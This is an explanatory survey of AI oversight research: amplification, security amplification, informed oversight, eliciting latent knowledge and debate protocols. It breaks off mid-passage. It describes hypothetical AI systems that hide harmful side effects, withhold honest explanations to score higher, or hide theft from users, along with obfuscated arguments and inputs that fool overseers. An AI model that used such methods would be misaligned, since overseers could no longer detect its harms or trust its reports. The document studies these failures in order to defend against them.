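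Voting can still work when the number of effective votes is low, depending on what the voters share. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine voters who are occasionally all affected by the same hidden condition. If the condition raises each voter's error rate to 30%, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time while it is present, and adding voters would bring that close to zero. If it raises the error rate to 90%, the majority is wrong 99.9% of the time, and adding voters makes this worse. *Odds Law* proves more generally that majority voting still converges on the truth, though more slowly, if shared causes never leave the voters more likely to be wrong than right.

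In practice, a majority vote sometimes does worse than the best single voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Unlike these models, Christiano's copies would discuss their proposals before voting. Discussion might have helped a model with the right answer persuade the others, but it might equally have led that model to accept a convincing error.

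These studies measured ordinary mistakes, and a shared harmful goal could be worse. If training has given a model a persistent goal of deceiving H, every copy has that goal, and c for that kind of failure is close to 1. Voting then protects H only from random sampling errors. Protecting against the shared goal would require separately trained models, and even those could acquire the same goal from similar data.

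*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) presents a procedure for such a group that doesn't require the models to judge one another's proposals. It draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and compares the probabilities that all the models give to that answer. With three models, of which the designer expects at least two to be safe, it accepts the answer with probability

```
(average of the two lowest probabilities) / (average of all three)
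```

An answer that only one model would give has a score of zero, so the procedure always rejects it. After a set number of rejections, the procedure gives no answer. This is safer than giving a bad one, but it could happen often if the safe models tend to produce different good plans. If the three models are copies with the same weights and the same prompt, their probabilities are equal and the procedure accepts everything.

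## Rare inputs that cause failure

Voting helps when copies of a model fail at random, but some inputs make every copy fail. *Universality and security amplification* describes a hypothetical argument clever enough to persuade Christiano to sabotage a project he is working on. If ten copies of him heard it, all ten would become saboteurs, so a vote among them would not help. Christiano calls any input with this effect an attack, whether or not somebody designed it.

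Even if attacks are extremely rare in ordinary use, a hostile person might search for them. An AI system might also find them by searching through millions of transport plans for the one H's team rates highest. If the team has a blind spot, the winning plan will probably exploit it.

### When a good average is enough

In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, who has worked on making language models very reliable, described two main difficulties in alignment. He credited Christiano with this division. The first is oversight, since people often can't tell whether an action was good. The second is preventing rare catastrophes, which would remain a problem even if people could judge every action perfectly.

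Rare failures matter much less if no single action can do serious harm, because developers can keep retraining a system on its mistakes, as they do with spam filters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on this kind of continuous training and concludes that a bound on the error rate might be enough in low-stakes settings, where people can tolerate a few mistakes.

A single mistake in a high-stakes setting might shut down a power grid, and retraining can't fix a failure in which the system disables its own retraining. In such cases, a guarantee has to cover every input, including untested ones.

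Christiano wants a worst-case guarantee against "malign" failures, in which the system stays competent but works towards a goal nobody intended. He thinks it is neither necessary nor possible to rule out incompetence in the worst case. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* restates his requirement in terms of acceptable behaviour: people could be happy with a model that always behaved acceptably and earned a high reward on average.

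Incompetence and malign failure can be hard to tell apart. If a capable system guesses people's preferences slightly wrong and then searches for whatever best satisfies its guess, the small mistake leads it to work against what those people want. Christiano hopes that corrigible systems would avoid this, but he calls this hope highly speculative.

### Weaknesses from the human and from training

A model can inherit weaknesses from H. Threats, tricks or a confusing screen can lead a person to make a terrible decision. A model that imitates H well will react to them the same way, and a model that learns to win H's approval may learn to use them on H. Training can also introduce weaknesses that H doesn't have, so that the model responds wildly to an input that no person would find strange.

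In October 2016, Christiano proposed security amplification to remedy the weaknesses that come from H by making inputs that cause failure harder to find. He measures a system's security by how hard it is to find an input on which the system fails to do even roughly what people want. The share of bad inputs is a less useful measure, because attackers don't choose inputs at random.

Each round has to multiply the difficulty, because adding a fixed amount would achieve very little. Suppose it takes an hour to find an input that makes H fail:

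| Rounds | Each round adds an hour | Each round doubles the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 10 | 11 hours | 6 weeks |
| 30 | 31 hours | 122,000 years |

H also has to be fairly secure to begin with. If random inputs often made H fail, this method probably couldn't help.

### Splitting attacks into harmless pieces

Christiano hopes that attacks are complicated. If no simple query is an attack, and a group splits every complicated query into simple ones, then no worker ever receives an attack. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complicated than the simplest attack on one worker, and a group made of such groups is even harder to attack.

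To define "complicated", *Universality and security amplification* imagines a well-meaning person picking a query at random, and lets μ(Q) be the probability that they pick Q. Half the time, the person first picks some other query and then takes one of its N subqueries at random. The complexity k, in bits, is higher for queries that the person is less likely to pick:

```
k(Q)   =  −log₂ μ(Q)

μ(Q′)  ≥  [ μ(Q1) + μ(Q2) + ... ] / 2N
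```

Here Q1, Q2 and so on are the queries that lead to the subquery Q′. For example, "When did [a] happen?" could come up both in deciding whether [a] caused the Great Depression and in deciding whether [a] resulted from the Spanish flu. Suppose N is 16 and 1,000 equally likely queries lead to Q′. Then Q′ is at least 1,000/32, or about 31, times as likely as any one of them, and so about five bits simpler. If only 32 queries lead to Q′, the formula doesn't guarantee that it is any simpler. A subquery therefore has to leave out so much that a worker can't easily guess the original query.

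Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition and expected to find a better one. He also needed simple queries to be safe, which he thought people could test. Ten people each writing a query every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and he guessed that people trying to write attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random queries contain no attack on a careful overseer, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. On the scale above, the simplest attack could then lie anywhere from about 27 to 100 bits, or higher.

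### The magic phrase

Christiano proposed meta-execution, in which workers pass pointers to data they haven't read, as the way to split queries. In his first example, a worker fails whenever she reads the phrase "not playing solitaire", and nobody knows that she has this weakness. An attacker puts the phrase in a message. The first worker receives only a pointer to the message, and the group builds up its meaning in small steps:

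```
the text whose characters are [a]
the sentence whose words are [b]
the claim that [c] has property [d]
     [d] = not having property [e]
     [e] = being engaged in activity [f]
```

One worker has seen the word "solitaire" in a sentence and can answer questions about it, while another has seen "not". The group can work out what the sentence means, although nobody has read the whole sentence.

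Now suppose the worker fails even if the phrase merely occurs to her. The group can choose its wording partly at random, so an attacker can't easily force anyone to produce a particular unusual phrase. The attacker would have to create a situation in which the workers were likely to think of the phrase anyway, which is probably much harder than typing it. If the phrase still comes up occasionally by chance, voting can help, because it won't come up for every copy at once. These measures don't protect a worker who fails at a phrase as common as "one more".

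This defence doesn't require anyone to discover the weakness, which matters because the attacker may be smarter than the workers. The group can also break long messages down in stages instead of examining every one word by word from the start. One round can teach the system to handle messages as separate sentences, and a later round can make its handling of sentences safer by splitting them into words.

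### Convincing but unsound

Splitting text into words doesn't help against an argument that is convincing but unsound, because somebody eventually has to judge it. Suppose an AI system gives a fifty-step argument for the tram that H would find irresistible, even though the bus lanes are better. The workers have to judge the argument without any of them reading all of it. For example, one worker might decide how to check whether [x] follows from [a] and [b] without opening any of the three pointers.

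Christiano's test is whether people would still approve of being persuaded once they understood how it happened. A person looks at an outline of the steps that led them to a conclusion and asks whether those steps should have convinced them. If an unsound argument passes, one of the steps may contain a trick, and the workers can split that step further. If no step contains a trick, the outline as a whole must be misleading.

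An attacker might find an argument that convinces H. A misleading outline of that argument might also convince H, as might an outline of how H judged the first outline, and so on without end. Christiano calls this a fixed point. Attacking the system would then never be harder than finding that one argument, however many rounds of security amplification a developer ran.

He found it very hard to construct a plausible example. He also wasn't sure that people should call an argument unreasonable if it survived so much scrutiny. His failure to find an example is only weak evidence, though, because he wants protection from attackers who are smarter than people.

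Some judgments can't be split into smaller questions. A person may react to a question within twenty seconds without being able to explain why, and a few such reactions may be badly wrong. The group can ask the question again with the details changed, compare the reactions to similar cases, and treat each reaction as one piece of evidence instead of as the answer. This would catch a reaction that depends on the wording, but not one that is wrong about the whole class of cases.

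Christiano thought people could test many of these ideas by acting as the workers themselves. In a later note on the proposal, he wrote that he still found the basic approach plausible but meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own.

### A group can fail when its workers don't

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He gave $5,000 to Wei Dai, $3,000 to Eric Langlois and $2,000 to the contributor William_S, for clearly explaining a design constraint that Christiano thought would make people less optimistic.

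Langlois argued that an attacker could control the group without corrupting any single worker. Meta-execution is Turing complete, meaning that with suitable workers it can run any computer program. For example, one pointer could hold the program's data and another the current position in it. A particular group may not be able to do this, but Langlois pointed out that computing systems often acquire the ability by accident. Attackers have taken over ordinary software by making pieces of its own code run in a different order. Similarly, an input might lead honest workers to carry out an attacker's program through steps that each look harmless.

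Langlois credited William Saunders with the point that developers might have to accept that such inputs exist and hope they are hard to find, but that a group whose workers each see very little is also less likely to notice one. Smaller inputs would then make the system as a whole less safe, even though each worker would be safer.

A group can also go wrong without an attacker. *Universality and security amplification* gives the example of a worker who asks what the user wants, then asks which behaviour would be best according to the answer. Both questions sound harmless, but together they start a search for whatever best fits an imperfect description of the user's wishes, and the user might strongly object to the result. Christiano concluded that H would need to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous, and that being sensible wouldn't be enough.

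### Safer workers who know less

Wei Dai's prize-winning objection extends his translation example, in which a group loses its knowledge of French when nobody reads whole sentences. He argued that knowledge of how to be helpful may be lost in the same way. When he tries to help someone, he forms a picture of that person, uses it to interpret the request, and looks for an action that respects their values and leaves them in control. Much of this depends on knowledge that he can't put into words or divide among workers.

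Suppose an employee asks an AI system to delete all files from before March because the auditors are coming. Someone who read the whole request would be suspicious, but a worker who receives only "List the files in [a] older than [b]" has no reason to be. By Christiano's measure of complexity, this subquestion is simpler because the worker can't guess where it came from, but her missing context also prevents her from recognising the harm.

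Wei Dai expected an overseer who learned only from small pieces to be too literal and to miss ambiguities without realising it. In his example, a user asks an AI system to make some money, and it secretly hacks into the user's bank because it doesn't know that this is against his morals. Christiano regarded this as incompetence that a capable system could easily avoid. In his view, the system would be incorrigible if it hid the theft because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it.

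This reply narrowed the disagreement. Christiano needs a starting core that avoids harmful optimisation and becomes better at understanding users as it grows, but the small pieces don't have to contain everything people know about being helpful. Wei Dai said he had no strong intuition about whether such a core was possible if corrigibility didn't include a typical human ability to understand the user. But until the system had that ability, it would have to refuse most useful work or risk mistakes like the one with the bank.

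Christiano answered, as he had for translation, that the system could recover lost knowledge from outside sources. In *Universality and security amplification*, he estimated about a 50% chance that a successful version would use an explicit core of reasoning that people understand, rather than a messy core learned from people. Wei Dai replied that consulting outside experts brings back the same dilemma. If the system asks them large questions, it may corrupt them and then learn from their corrupted answers, but small questions won't draw out everything they know. Christiano accepted that the system would have to weigh benefits against risks, but thought this at least separated the problem from training the system.

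Wei Dai also concluded that the method could be safe if it split tasks finely enough, or as capable as its rivals if it didn't, but not both. Christiano answered that he was trying to match particular techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and that copying human expertise was a different problem. This answer works for a program like AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It is less convincing for today's language models, which get much of their ability from human writing and can use it best when they read a passage whole.

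### Searching for failures that training introduced

Even a perfectly secure H could train an insecure model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) considers the imitative version of iterated amplification less vulnerable than training on a learned reward, partly because the model has an incentive to avoid asking its helpers questions that would make them fail. But the helpers are copies of the model, so it may be good at predicting where they fail, and an error in one subanswer could spread through the rest of the tree.

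FAR.AI's best guess in 2023 was that a moderately well-funded attacker could exploit any learned system that did a non-trivial task. Greater ability hadn't solved the problem. KataGo plays Go better than any human, but FAR.AI researchers and their colleagues trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of their games, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

In 2018, Christiano described three ways to deal with malign failures that training introduces: adversarial training, interpretability and verification. All three work better when the overseer is smarter than the model and can recognise a catastrophic output. Amplification is supposed to provide such an overseer.

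In adversarial training, a person or a second model searches for inputs that cause failure, and the developer trains the model to handle them. The search can always miss some. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find about two dozen failures, and a thousand years only about ten more. A model in wide use will come across far more situations than any search can try.

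Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested the method on a language model that continued stories. A second network, the classifier, had to reject every continuation in which somebody got injured. People looked for injuries that the classifier missed, sometimes with a software tool, and the researchers trained it on those examples. People then needed about twice as long to find a new failure, 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool and 44 instead of 20 without it. This is an improvement by Christiano's measure of security, but only one doubling, and people could still find failures.

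Letting the adversary describe an input without producing it can make the search easier. Suppose a model would behave badly only after reading convincing news from 2040. Nobody can write that news today, but the adversary can propose "an input that proves it is 2040", and the overseer can try to work out from the model's internals what the model would do. Christiano also considered letting the adversary alter part of the model's internal computation directly, but an adversary with too much freedom to do this could make any model fail.

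The search for these inputs still isn't guaranteed to find them. In 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* suggested that strong guarantees about exploration, for example through methods for drawing out the contexts in which a model misbehaves, might make it possible to go beyond low-stakes settings.

### Looking inside and proving safety

Interpretability means examining a model's internal computation to learn how it reaches its outputs. Christiano illustrates its use with an analogy in which aliens breed humans to solve mathematics problems. The humans always do the work, so tests of their behaviour reveal no problem. If the aliens could read the humans' minds, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

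Christiano argued that inspection might be feasible because a malign failure requires intelligence, and training develops only the parts of a network that do something on the training data. The part that would plan an escape must therefore already be active during training, if only to check whether an escape is possible. So an inspector might find it by studying the model on ordinary data, without having the input that would trigger it. Christiano warned that the argument is subtle and easy to get wrong.

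Developers might also misuse what they find. If they keep training the model until their tools detect nothing bad, they may remove only the failures that people can understand. Christiano recommended that developers who weren't confident in their methods treat even one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

Verification aims to prove that no input makes the model behave badly. Such proofs are very hard for large networks, and they also require a mathematical definition of bad behaviour. Christiano suggested using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the definition, then using each verified model to help define safe behaviour for the next. Researchers would still have to verify the first model, perhaps on a small range of questions.

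By early 2023, a verification method called DensePure could certify an image classifier's answers as correct for 77.8% of test images, meaning that no change to the pixels within a tiny limit could make the classifier wrong. With a limit three times as large, which still allowed only changes too small for people to see, the figure fell to 54.6%. On unaltered images, the best classifiers got 91% right. A limit on pixel changes is also easy to define mathematically, but nobody has a comparable definition of every input that might lead an AI system to betray its users.

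### Estimating the chance of catastrophe

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is trying to use a model's structure to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically. This could help with failures that occur once in a quadrillion decisions, which no realistic test would catch. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

One of its researchers, writing for himself, explains that an estimator should be "mechanistic", which means roughly that it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour someone has seen. His example has nothing to do with AI. Give each whole number up to 2³⁰ a score λ of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. To estimate the average score, one can check m of the numbers and calculate either of these:

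```
Sampling:      (sum of the m scores) / m
Mechanistic:   (sum of the m scores) / 2³⁰
```

Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and gets 540 pluses and 460 minuses, a sum of 80. Sampling gives an average of 0.08, on the assumption that the other billion numbers follow the same pattern. The mechanistic estimate is about 0.00000007, on the assumption that pluses and minuses balance and that one score can't be used to predict another, so each number checked changes only its own tiny share of the total.

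That assumption may be wrong. ARC is betting that any large departure from such an estimate has a structural reason, which someone can find and give to the estimator as advice. For a neural network, the reason would be whatever the network learned in training. Distrusting samples also helps against a deceptive model, which might behave well on every input people test.

ARC conjectures that every network design has a mechanistic estimator that, averaged over random weights, does at least as well as sampling. For one simple kind of network, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. The algorithm starts with a description of the inputs and calculates statistics for each layer in turn.

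Trained networks are much harder to analyse because their weights aren't random. ARC hopes to record each new structure as training adds it, partly because a finished network could in principle work in ways that no feasible inspection would reveal. The researcher says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It has spent little time on realistic inputs, and recently even less on defining the behaviour that training should reward.

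The estimate would also apply only to the inputs that the developer describes. A tiny chance of failure in ordinary use doesn't show that the model can withstand an attacker who can choose inputs outside that description. For now, the researcher wants good examples on simple models of computation, and says that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

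## What the overseer can know about the model it trains

When H's team trains a model with a reward, the team can penalise only the harm it notices, and the model may predict harm that the team doesn't. Yudkowsky gives the simple example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube while secretly sending phone signals.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky describes the problem of "X and only X", in which X is easy to measure but the developer wants a system optimised for X and not also for some hidden Y. Careless developers can start training on the measure of X, while careful ones must first solve a new basic problem. Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that such difficulties would together add two years to the time needed to develop a safe system.

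According to Christiano, a model optimised only for X may become good at X but also pursue Y, choosing actions that serve both. The overseer therefore has to find out what effects the model predicted its action would have.

### Informed oversight

Christiano's answer combines informed oversight with a search for inputs that would make the model fail. In informed oversight, an overseer smarter than the model has access to what the model knew when it acted. Christiano considered both parts hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either.

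Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent B that scores the actions of a weak agent A. If A can't estimate an action's true value better than B can, then A does best by B's standards when it maximises the score. According to the article, this is difficult to arrange even when B is smarter than A.

Suppose a model picks two large prime numbers, multiplies them, and uses the product to lock a city's tram control system. The model can open the lock later because it knows the primes. A far more capable overseer that sees only the product may be unable to recover them. The model has this advantage because it chose the primes, and the overseer can remove the advantage only by examining how the model chose them.

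Christiano suggested training a second model to explain the first one's actions, with the two sharing weights so that the explainer can draw on the same knowledge. Someone still has to reward good explanations. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* discusses a version in which one agent supplies both the action and the explanation. The agent's score is the overseer's rating of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. This gives the agent a reason to withhold a good explanation if it would lower the rating by more than it adds for informativeness. For example, if admitting to the phone signals earned 2 points for informativeness but lowered the rating by 5, the agent would score higher with a bland explanation.

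Distillation by imitation avoids part of this difficulty because nobody scores the model's answers, but developers would still need to know whether the trained model had acquired aims of its own.

### Universality

Christiano tried to define how much the overseer has to know. He calls an overseer universal if it is at least as well informed as any computation it might oversee. The overseer may use slightly more resources than the computation, and in the practical version it may also inspect the computation's internals.

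People can find out what the overseer believes by asking it. But a trained network may not answer questions honestly, or at all, so they have to infer its beliefs from its behavior. For example, if they assume that a chess program is trying to win, they can work out from its moves which lines of play it considers good. Other assumptions would suggest other beliefs, and a universal overseer has to match every set of beliefs that a reasonable method could ascribe to the network.

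"Better informed" also needs a definition. Let E be the expectations of the person who is deciding whom to trust, E_A those of the overseer, and E_C those ascribed to the computation. The overseer dominates the computation if, for every bounded quantity X,

```
E[ X | Φ(E_A, E_C) ]  =  E[ E_A(X) | Φ(E_A, E_C) ]
```

where Φ is any simple fact about the two sets of expectations. Suppose a network expects the tram to carry 40,000 passengers a day and the overseer expects 30,000. A person who learns both figures should expect about 30,000. The network's estimate gives them no reason to move away from the overseer's.

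This property would support the step from a benign overseer to a benign model. If training leads the model to choose plan 1 over plan 2 because plan 1 scores higher, the overseer must believe that plan 1 is better. People who trust the overseer's beliefs over the model's and their own should then expect the same. If the model had predicted harm from plan 1, that harm would already have lowered the plan's score. Christiano came to think that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH, the ideal tree of people consulting one another, is universal.

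The requirement is demanding because people often have good reason to trust predictions they can't explain. For example, a computation might search through many small programs, keep one that predicted past data well, and apply it to new cases. If that program's success gives people reason to believe something, the overseer has to know it too. If the program relies on a rule such as "Bob's eyes twitch when he lies", HCH can check how well the rule fits the data and then use it. If the program simulates a room atom by atom, HCH has to work out from the atoms what the people in the room are doing. And if the program predicts well only to earn trust that it will later exploit, the overseer can't rely on its record and has to know what is happening inside it.

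The definition of universality is partly subjective because it depends on what the person judging already knows. Engineers might reasonably consider their overseer universal while a user with different beliefs doesn't. The definition also conflicts with meta-execution, in which workers see only small pieces of the input, because a group that can't use what people know from reading whole passages isn't universal from those people's point of view. Christiano didn't think any of the practical designs he listed would plausibly be universal without further mechanisms.

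### Errors that nobody can locate

HCH has to reach its knowledge by splitting questions, so universality requires a good enough set of steps that people can trust. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found a serious obstacle when they had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. Each debater broke an answer into claims, and the debate then focused on one disputed claim at a time. The researchers blocked several ways of cheating, such as evasion and ambiguity, but dishonest debaters could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

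A simplified example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, and is therefore prime. The honest expert knows that at least one claim is false, but she can't reliably tell which. If she could, she could find a factor by repeating the process with other values of X, and she isn't able to factor the number.

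Barnes and Christiano consider this example too easy, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that rest on factoring. The physics arguments were harder to recognise. To defend a wrong answer, a debater looks for a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has about an even chance of being true otherwise. The debater asserts the claim, argues that the answer follows from it, and then does the same with more claims. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 1 in 1,024, so the argument almost certainly contains a false claim. Even the debater doesn't know which one it is, so questioning the debater won't reveal it.

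Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones, since both may be long and a single error may be enough to ruin either. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, judges often had to be at least 99% confident about individual points to reach the right verdict, which is probably too much to ask. Checking a few steps won't separate the two kinds of argument, because the checked steps will almost always be right even in a dishonest one.

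This problem affects amplification as much as debate. Suppose a model supports the tram with an argument of a billion small steps, one of which is wrong. If H's team checks a million of them at random, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the error. Splitting the argument in half doesn't help if no helper can tell which half contains the error. Christiano had hoped that a team could confirm a huge argument by exploring a few well-chosen branches. He and Barnes later concluded that people may be able to trust only arguments that are short enough to search or that still hold despite a few errors. In the second kind, a random search would soon find a flaw if there were enough flaws to matter.

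Distillation makes this harder because it replaces explicit steps with shortcuts. A model may correctly pick the tram using its shortcuts, while the only argument that people could follow has a completely different structure. The model's concepts may then be useless for finding the flaw in an argument, whether someone else's or its own.

### From arguments to latent knowledge

Human experts are in a similar position. A doctor may be right to be 90% sure of a diagnosis without being able to write a proof that a layperson could check line by line, because part of her confidence comes from the thousands of patients she has seen. Barnes and Christiano thought many important decisions were like this. For such decisions, people would need some way to trust what a model had learned from data without turning it into an explicit argument.

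That conclusion leads to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a model to report what it knows when people can't check the report. Christiano took up this problem next at ARC, which set it out in December 2021. He had already left OpenAI for ARC when he spoke to Filan that month.

ARC's example is a vault that holds a diamond. One network predicts what the vault's cameras will show, and a second, the reporter, reads the first network's internals and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can label the easy cases, but two different kinds of reporter would fit those labels equally well. One translates the information about the vault in the first network's internals, and the other works out what a person watching the screen would believe. They disagree only when something has fooled the person, for instance if a thief has put a photograph in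 front of the camera, and in those cases nobody can supply the correct label.

A reporter of the first kind would give H the information that informed oversight requires. H could ask whether a program sends phone signals and get an answer based on what the model knows, without needing an argument that people could follow. This approach no longer relies on explicit steps alone to recover everything a model knows. ARC published the problem without a solution.

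### Debate with every step written out

Other researchers kept the explicit steps and looked for rules under which checking them provably works, mostly by studying debate. The original 2018 theory assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could find any error, however well hidden, which real models can't do.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, dropped that assumption for the honest debater. They treat human judgment as an oracle, a source that answers yes or no when asked about a single point. The debaters can predict its answers because they have learned a lot about how people judge things. For a task such as checking a legal contract, the basic protocol is short:

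1. Debater A writes out the entire check, including how a person would judge each point.
2. Debater B names one step that it considers wrong.
3. A person judges that step alone. If it is right, A wins, and if it is wrong, B wins.

B can find a false step by going through the text, so A gains nothing by including one. The person makes only one judgment, however long the contract is. The general theorem covers any problem whose solution people could confirm by judging every step of a written argument of manageable length. The honest debater wins with only slightly more computation than the argument itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The theorem also holds if human judgments vary at random. A then predicts probabilities, and the number of human judgments is still fixed. The researchers checked their main result for this case with the proof assistant Lean 4.

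The assumption that A can write everything out is demanding. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps of its own, each of which takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, so the full argument has a million steps. A could instead write only its own 1,000 steps and explain just the one that B picks, for a total of 2,000. But B may detect that one of the 1,000 steps is wrong without being able to locate it, which is the obfuscated argument problem again. One possible remedy is to let B challenge A with similar subproblems whose answers B has secretly planted. If A can't solve them, A probably couldn't solve the original ones either. This works for some classes of problem and fails for others.

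### Giving odds on each step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's role. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 necessary steps and one is wrong, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right, so the argument as a whole probably contains an error and its conclusion doesn't stand. Alice can win only by showing that Bob misjudged a particular step, which she can't reliably do. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to find the false step himself.

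Some honest arguments also fail under the new rule. If all 1,000 steps are right, Bob can give each one a probability of 99.9%. Each error is too small for a judge to notice, but together they make the conclusion look unlikely. The theorem therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the subclaims' probabilities change slightly. For example, an argument for the tram is stable if it rests on ten separate studies and any six would be enough. To defeat it, Bob would have to give several studies probabilities that are far too low, and Alice could pick one and show that he was wrong.

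| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|
| Problems covered | A person could check a complete written argument for the answer | A checkable argument exists for whichever answer is right, yes or no |
| What the honest prover needs | Every step written out | One stable split into subproblems it can solve |
| Protection against a false claim | An efficient honest opponent wins, even if the liar has unlimited computing power | An honest estimator wins on average, with computation comparable to the liar's |
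| If the prover can't meet the condition | It can't finish the argument | It loses, even if its claim is true |

Stability matters only for usefulness, because an honest Bob can still beat a false argument that is unstable. Obfuscation then leads to the rejection of true claims, which is safer than the acceptance of false ones. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and joined as co-authors on the July 2026 revision.

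Some of this carries over to amplification. H can ask one helper to write out an argument in full and another to look for a false step, and a single human judgment then settles any dispute. H can also ask for probabilities and refuse to rely on conclusions that would no longer hold if those probabilities shifted slightly. But the theorems depend on competition. Alice points out Bob's mistakes because she wins by doing so, whereas helpers in amplification are copies that are supposed to cooperate. Without an Alice who gains by correcting low estimates, a cautious H would reject many sound arguments, with nobody to defend them. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for guarantees of this type with a single prover, a setting closer to amplification.

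Both theorems also describe how well-trained debaters would play, but they don't show that training will produce such debaters, or that a model will behave well on inputs unlike those it trained on. Prover-estimator debate aims for correct answers to almost all questions drawn from a given distribution, so it does little to prevent an error on a one-in-a-quadrillion decision.

### When the person makes mistakes

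The debate theorems treat human judgment as the standard of correctness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, instead allows for human error in checking a claim whose truth doesn't depend on human judgment. The person questions a single model and accepts its claim once enough checks have passed. They reject the claim if a check fails or the rounds run out.

Under the first theorem, the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever the model does. This requires each application to supply limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Under the second theorem, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all the rounds, of the chances that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly, as long as the budget allows enough rounds. Adding checks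 therefore makes false claims less likely to pass, but also makes true claims more likely to fail by accident.

The paper's example is a conference schedule, which someone checks by picking requirements at random. Suppose there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks one. Each random check has a 1% chance of finding the conflict, so it takes 299 checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Checking all 100 would be quicker. If the person also wrongly rejects a correct entry 1% of the time, a perfect schedule passes all 299 checks only about 5% of the time. This is the same problem as the obfuscated argument, where a single error is hidden among many sound steps.

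The method does much better when any error shows up in a large share of the checks. A standard random test of a matrix multiplication catches a wrong result at least half the time, so five tests miss it at most once in 32. Under the paper's assumptions about mental effort, five such tests meet both error targets, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same total effort doesn't. The guarantees are most useful for tasks where errors are this easy to detect, and a transport plan has no obvious equivalent test.

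The paper also reports simulations in which a second language model played the person. On two sets of difficult questions, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, answers that the second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. In two further tests, the second model rejected most of the wrong answers that the first model was told to defend. Since no people took part, the simulations can't provide the human error rates that the theorems depend on.

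### How weaker overseers have done

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested how accurately people and an AI system could check 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. The AI checker searched the web, produced 50 verdicts per sentence and took the majority. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for majority votes among them.

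People still did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where at most 62% of its verdicts agreed, getting 71.3% right compared with 60.5%. Handing those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving people the AI's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. This suggests that H should ask helpers for evidence before asking for their conclusions. But as people got more practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and other leading forms of assistance made them do worse.

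Weak overseers can also restrain a strong agent without understanding it fully. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the agent proposes several actions, and each overseer scores them along with a safe default such as doing nothing. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

```
(usefulness to the agent)  −  λ × (total difference from the default in the overseers' scores)
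```

After each action, λ rises by η(1 − α) if the action did harm and falls by ηα if it didn't, where η sets the size of the adjustments and α is the acceptable rate of harm. With α at 5%, one harmful action raises λ as much as nineteen harmless ones lower it, so the long-run rate of harm settles at or below 5%. On a modified set of programming tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was working against them, and harm occurred at close to the chosen rate. However, the system has to observe the harm afterwards, so a program that secretly sent phone signals would count as harmless and λ would fall.

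The same paper cites work by Engels and colleagues (2025) on how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and a possibly misaligned model. This matters for iterated amplification because oversight has to succeed in every round.

If amplification fails to produce a stronger overseer, developers may have to train a strong model on a weaker one's judgments and hope that it learns what the weaker one was trying to teach. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents look for better ways to do this. A small model with half a billion parameters labelled which of two chat answers was better, and a model with 4 billion parameters learned from the labels. The researchers measured the share of the performance gap that training recovered:

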